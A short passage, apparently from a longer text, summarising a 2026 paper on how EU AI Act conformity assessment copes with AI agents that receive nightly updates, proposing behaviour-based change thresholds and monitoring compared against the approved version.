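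Regulators face the same difficulty. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that both EU routes for showing that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act assume an assessment at one point in time. The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but nightly updates could add up to one even if no single night's change is substantial. The paper calls for a threshold based on changes in the whole system's behaviour, and for monitoring that feeds into periodic reassessment. A regulator applying such a threshold would have to compare the system with the version it had approved, because, as with the vendor, comparisons with the day before could miss gradual change.
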